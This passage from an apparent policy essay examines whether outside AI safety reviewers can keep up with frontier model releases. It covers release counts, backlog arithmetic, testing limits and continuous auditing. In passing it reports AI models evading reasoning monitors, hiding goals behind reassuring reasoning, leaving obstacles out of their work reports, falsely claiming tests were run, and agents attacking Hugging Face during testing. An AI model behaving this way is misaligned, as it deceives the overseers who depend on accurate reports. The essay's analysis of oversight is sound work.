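| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1st), Opus 5.5 (22nd), Sonnet 5.5 (28th) | GPT-6 Astra (3rd), GPT-6 Sol (22nd), GPT-6.1 (29th) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2nd), Gemini 4 Argon (30th, limited at first) | |
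| October | | | Gemini 4 Carbon (28th, limited) | OpenAI cards and addenda on the 7th, 26th, 29th and 30th |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th) | GPT-6.2 (17th) | Gemini 4 Neon (19th) | |

Fable and Mythos count as one release here because they share the same weights and system card. The preview and the full version of GPT-5.6 count as two.

On that basis, Anthropic averaged one release every 25 days between February and November, OpenAI one every 36 days over the same period, and Google one about every 25 days from mid-August. Together, the three companies made 13 releases between 13 August and 19 November, or one every eight days. The releases came in bunches, with five between 22 and 30 September.

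Developers usually publish a long document with each release. systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, a wiki page, lists a system card for every Claude model released between February and June. OpenAI also publishes documents between its main releases. It published the update card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October, another addendum on GPT-6 Luna on 29 October, and *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), about a life-sciences model, on 30 October. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists further cards for models that handle images, live conversation and cybersecurity.

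Companies sometimes correct the cards too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally described the alignment risk as "low" in its summary. Sixteen days later, Anthropic changed this to "very low" to match the body of the card. Anyone who quoted the summary in the meantime reported a higher risk than the one Anthropic had settled on. Anthropic listed the change at the front of the card, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log, so watchdogs that recheck the cards can find such corrections quickly.

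### How long do reviews take?

| Review | Length | Releases by the three companies in that time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | 6 days | About 1 |
| Outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | 1 week | About 1 |
| Minimum for most outside tests under the EU code of practice | 20 business days | About 3 |
| Future of Life Institute's July index, from evidence cut-off to publication | At least 4 weeks | At least 3 |
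| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | 6 weeks | About 5 |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | 4 months | About 15 |
| A contested case on the NRC's new Standard track | 262 days | About 32 |
| Maximum for an NRC decision on a new reactor | 18 months | About 67 |

The last column uses the autumn average of one release every eight days, so it overstates the pace earlier in the year. But even at its slower February-to-November average, Anthropic alone would release about 22 models during an 18-month reactor review. A utility may amend its application during the review, but intervenors can generally assume they are still arguing about the same reactor.

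### A simple backlog

A team that takes six weeks to review each release will fall behind if the companies it covers put out a release every three weeks between them. Two releases arrive during each review, so the backlog grows by one every six weeks and reaches eight or nine after a year.

If an outside team takes R weeks to review a release and a new release arrives every I weeks, the team's backlog grows by 1/I − 1/R reviews a week. This assumes that the team works on one release at a time, skips none, and never gets faster, and that every release needs the same amount of work.

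With the real figures, a team that takes six weeks per review would fall one review behind about every 33 weeks if it covered only OpenAI, and every nine weeks if it covered only Anthropic. If it covered all three companies at the autumn release pace, about five releases would arrive during each review, putting it four further behind. Keeping up with these three companies would take six such teams, and the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine.

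In practice, a watchdog would skip most releases rather than let its backlog grow indefinitely. One team would review about one in five, and developers would have some influence over which ones because they decide what to publicise.

### Days instead of weeks

Invited evaluators can start testing before a release but often get little time. In July 2026, some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that their time with unreleased models had shrunk, in some cases from weeks to days. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer limited how fast they could send requests, and they quickly reached their usage caps.

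These limits restrict what a test can show. If three evaluators equally share a connection that accepts 60 requests a minute, each could send about 200,000 requests in a week of nonstop testing. If a long task takes 200 requests, that is enough for about 1,000 tasks. By the earlier 3/n rule, 1,000 tasks with no failures would rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 330. Four weeks of testing would lower that threshold to about 1 in 1,300.

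Short tests also tend to be shallow. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. But evaluators with longer access might test something rather different from what customers get, because a model may change a lot during the 20 business days before its release.

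Even with more time to review models, outside evaluators would still face other problems, including cost. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Axios about a request to build a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Details of one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. One AI company made the worrying suggestion that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

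Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short testing windows and limited access on the voluntary arrangement, in which evaluators have to maintain good relations with the company. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, likewise says that Apollo Research, METR and even the US government's testers lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

### What a test of the finished model can miss

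Some problems may be easier to see during training than afterwards. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers a model that secretly pursues its own goals. Testers of the finished model would miss this only if the model were good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning were too hard to interpret. An earlier checkpoint's reasoning might still reveal those goals, before further training hid them.

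A developer could accidentally teach a model to write reassuring reasoning without changing what the model does. This could happen if staff trained the model on more pleasant examples every time they noticed alarming reasoning, though doing so once may be sensible. An outsider who sees only the final model can't tell how often staff intervened this way. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to test checkpoints, inspect training data and review a log of the developer's interventions.

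Apollo admits it is very uncertain whether such goals would be easier to detect during training, and it hopes to do these assessments itself. But its argument about timing is persuasive. Testing the final model can delay a release, whereas evaluators can review a training run while it is under way.

A model can also do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm". Watchdogs may not know that an unreleased model exists. The public learned of Anthropic's Mythos in March 2026 only because drafts of a blog post leaked. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave selected organisations access, but the public could not use a model of that class until Fable 5 came out nine weeks later.

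Outsiders had only three days to test Fable 5 before Anthropic withdrew it from all customers on 12 June, after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic didn't begin restoring access until 1 July.

### Findings that arrive after the release

Invited evaluators can still influence a release. Anthropic says their results contribute to its launch decisions, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already included alignment tests by Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute when it was published. A watchdog that first sees the card at publication can at best get the company to fix something later.

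OpenAI's missing risk tiers show how outside review can lag behind releases. An outsider could have spotted the omission when the GPT-5.6 preview came out in June, but could not have filed a complaint that also covered the full GPT-5.6 and Astra until both were on sale. By contrast, an intervenor can object before the NRC grants a licence.

### Evidence about a superseded model

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July index on 3 June, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic's July grade was therefore based on evidence that predated its most capable public model.

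Evaluators with inside access have the same problem. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November, but the review's conclusion about catastrophic risk applied to the models of 15 July. Anthropic made four more releases between those dates and a fifth on 9 November. METR also published a separate assessment of Anthropic's research that covered October, so its work overall was less out of date than the review alone.

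Evidence about an old model is still useful for some purposes. If a company broke a promise when it released one model, replacing that model doesn't undo the breach, and a pattern across several models may reveal more than any single test. A measured jailbreak rate goes out of date much faster, because the next version may have different safeguards.

### Rules that change during the review

Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its safety framework in February and was using version 3.3 by 9 June. A watchdog has to establish which version applied to a release before it can say whether Anthropic complied.

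Some thresholds have also changed. Version 2.2 had a threshold called AI R&D-4 for a model's ability to automate AI research. By June, Anthropic had replaced it with one about misaligned systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. Anthropic described the new threshold as similar in spirit and said it would probably include several past models. The new threshold may therefore be stricter in some respects, but a watchdog that had gathered evidence about AI R&D-4 would have to work out how much of that evidence still applied.

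If comparing two versions and rechecking old complaints took a week, moving from 3.0 to 3.3 one version at a time would take three weeks, half of a six-week review. OpenAI creates a different kind of extra work because its Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework apply to the same models. A reviewer has to check each release against both and decide what to do where they differ.

### Aren't many of these releases small updates?

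Many new models are minor updates, and not all of them need a six-week review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and the June card says much the same about Opus 4.7 and 4.8 compared with earlier models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for reviewing a minor update.

The team could review only models that plausibly raised a company's highest level of capability. For Anthropic, these might be Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and its two updates. For OpenAI, they might be GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. That makes 11 releases, or about one every four weeks. If each review took six weeks, a team covering both companies would still fall behind, but only by about one review every three months.

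Watchdogs can't always tell from a version number which updates are small. GPT-6.2 sounds like a minor revision of GPT-6, but OpenAI's highlights, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), included several important changes. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It was also better than its predecessor at evading some monitoring of its reasoning, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A watchdog that skipped the card because of the version number would have missed these changes, although the first few pages described them. Reading the summary of every card and then choosing which models to study therefore seems a reasonable compromise, but it works only as long as developers report bad news as frankly as OpenAI did here.

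A product can also change without a new version number. When a safety filter in Anthropic's apps blocks a request to Fable 5, the most recent Opus model answers instead. That was Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 launched, so the release of Opus 5 in July could have changed the answers Fable 5 users got to questions about hacking. Two days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic also updated its card to describe a different safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop rival models. A watchdog's results from those first two days might not have applied by the end of the week.

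### Can AI tools speed up the work?

They can help with reading, although one experienced person can already read quickly. Mowshowitz published a review of the GPT-6.2 card four days after the release, while on holiday. Concentrating on what is new makes this speed possible. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz skimmed the parts of a 319-page card that had changed little since earlier ones.

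Software can watch for changes, too. ConductAtlas' *Model System Cards*, a page from a company that sells such alerts, reported 27 documented changes at OpenAI in 30 days. But one change ConductAtlas recorded, on an OpenAI system card page in September, only replaced links to related articles. The service correctly rated it as minor, but someone still has to judge less obvious changes.

Testing is harder to speed up, because a faster tool doesn't raise a developer's usage cap. Suppose half of a six-week review is reading and half is testing. If AI makes the reading ten times faster but doesn't speed up the testing, the review still takes 3.3 weeks. That would be fast enough to keep up with Anthropic alone, but far too slow for all three companies at the autumn pace.

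AI tools also make mistakes that could harm a group that publishes accusations. Anthropic's June card describes staff using Mythos 5 to improve a testing system with a single prompt. It also describes the model claiming to have tested work from end to end when it hadn't, and reporting a security problem based on a test it had never run. A watchdog would have to check such results carefully before publishing them, which would use up some of the time saved.

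### Reviewing the company continuously

Reviewers could instead study the whole company over time and treat each model as a change to something they already understand. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, carry out extra reviews after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor fast-changing parts such as the behaviour of the public product. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when they no longer do.

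The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) proposes similar triggers for testing, including a model beating the previous best during training, a major new feature such as web search, and an outside advance that lets people get more out of an existing model.

Anthropic already organises its documents partly in this way. Its Risk Reports cover all its models and protections, while a system card explains how a new model changes that assessment. The assessment can also change for other reasons. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it had become more uncertain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

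Reviewers could save a lot of work by studying each company for six weeks twice a year and spending one week on each release. At the autumn pace, the three companies would make about 45 releases a year, and reviewing each for six weeks would take 270 team-weeks, enough work for six teams. The combined approach would take 36 + 45 = 81 team-weeks, which two teams could manage.

Reviewing a developer's management couldn't fully replace testing its individual models. An auditor who knew OpenAI's management thoroughly would still have to test GPT-6.2 to learn how often the model omits obstacles from its reports. The deeper parts of a management review also depend on access to staff and internal records, which uninvited watchdogs don't have.

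A small group could still do some monitoring from outside. At the earlier assumed price of 2 cents per short exchange, running the same 30,000 tests on a public model every week would cost $31,200 a year, about the size of The Midas Project's largest early grant. If an update noticeably weakened a safeguard that the tests covered, the group could find out within a week, but it would learn nothing about the models that OpenAI's staff were already using in private.
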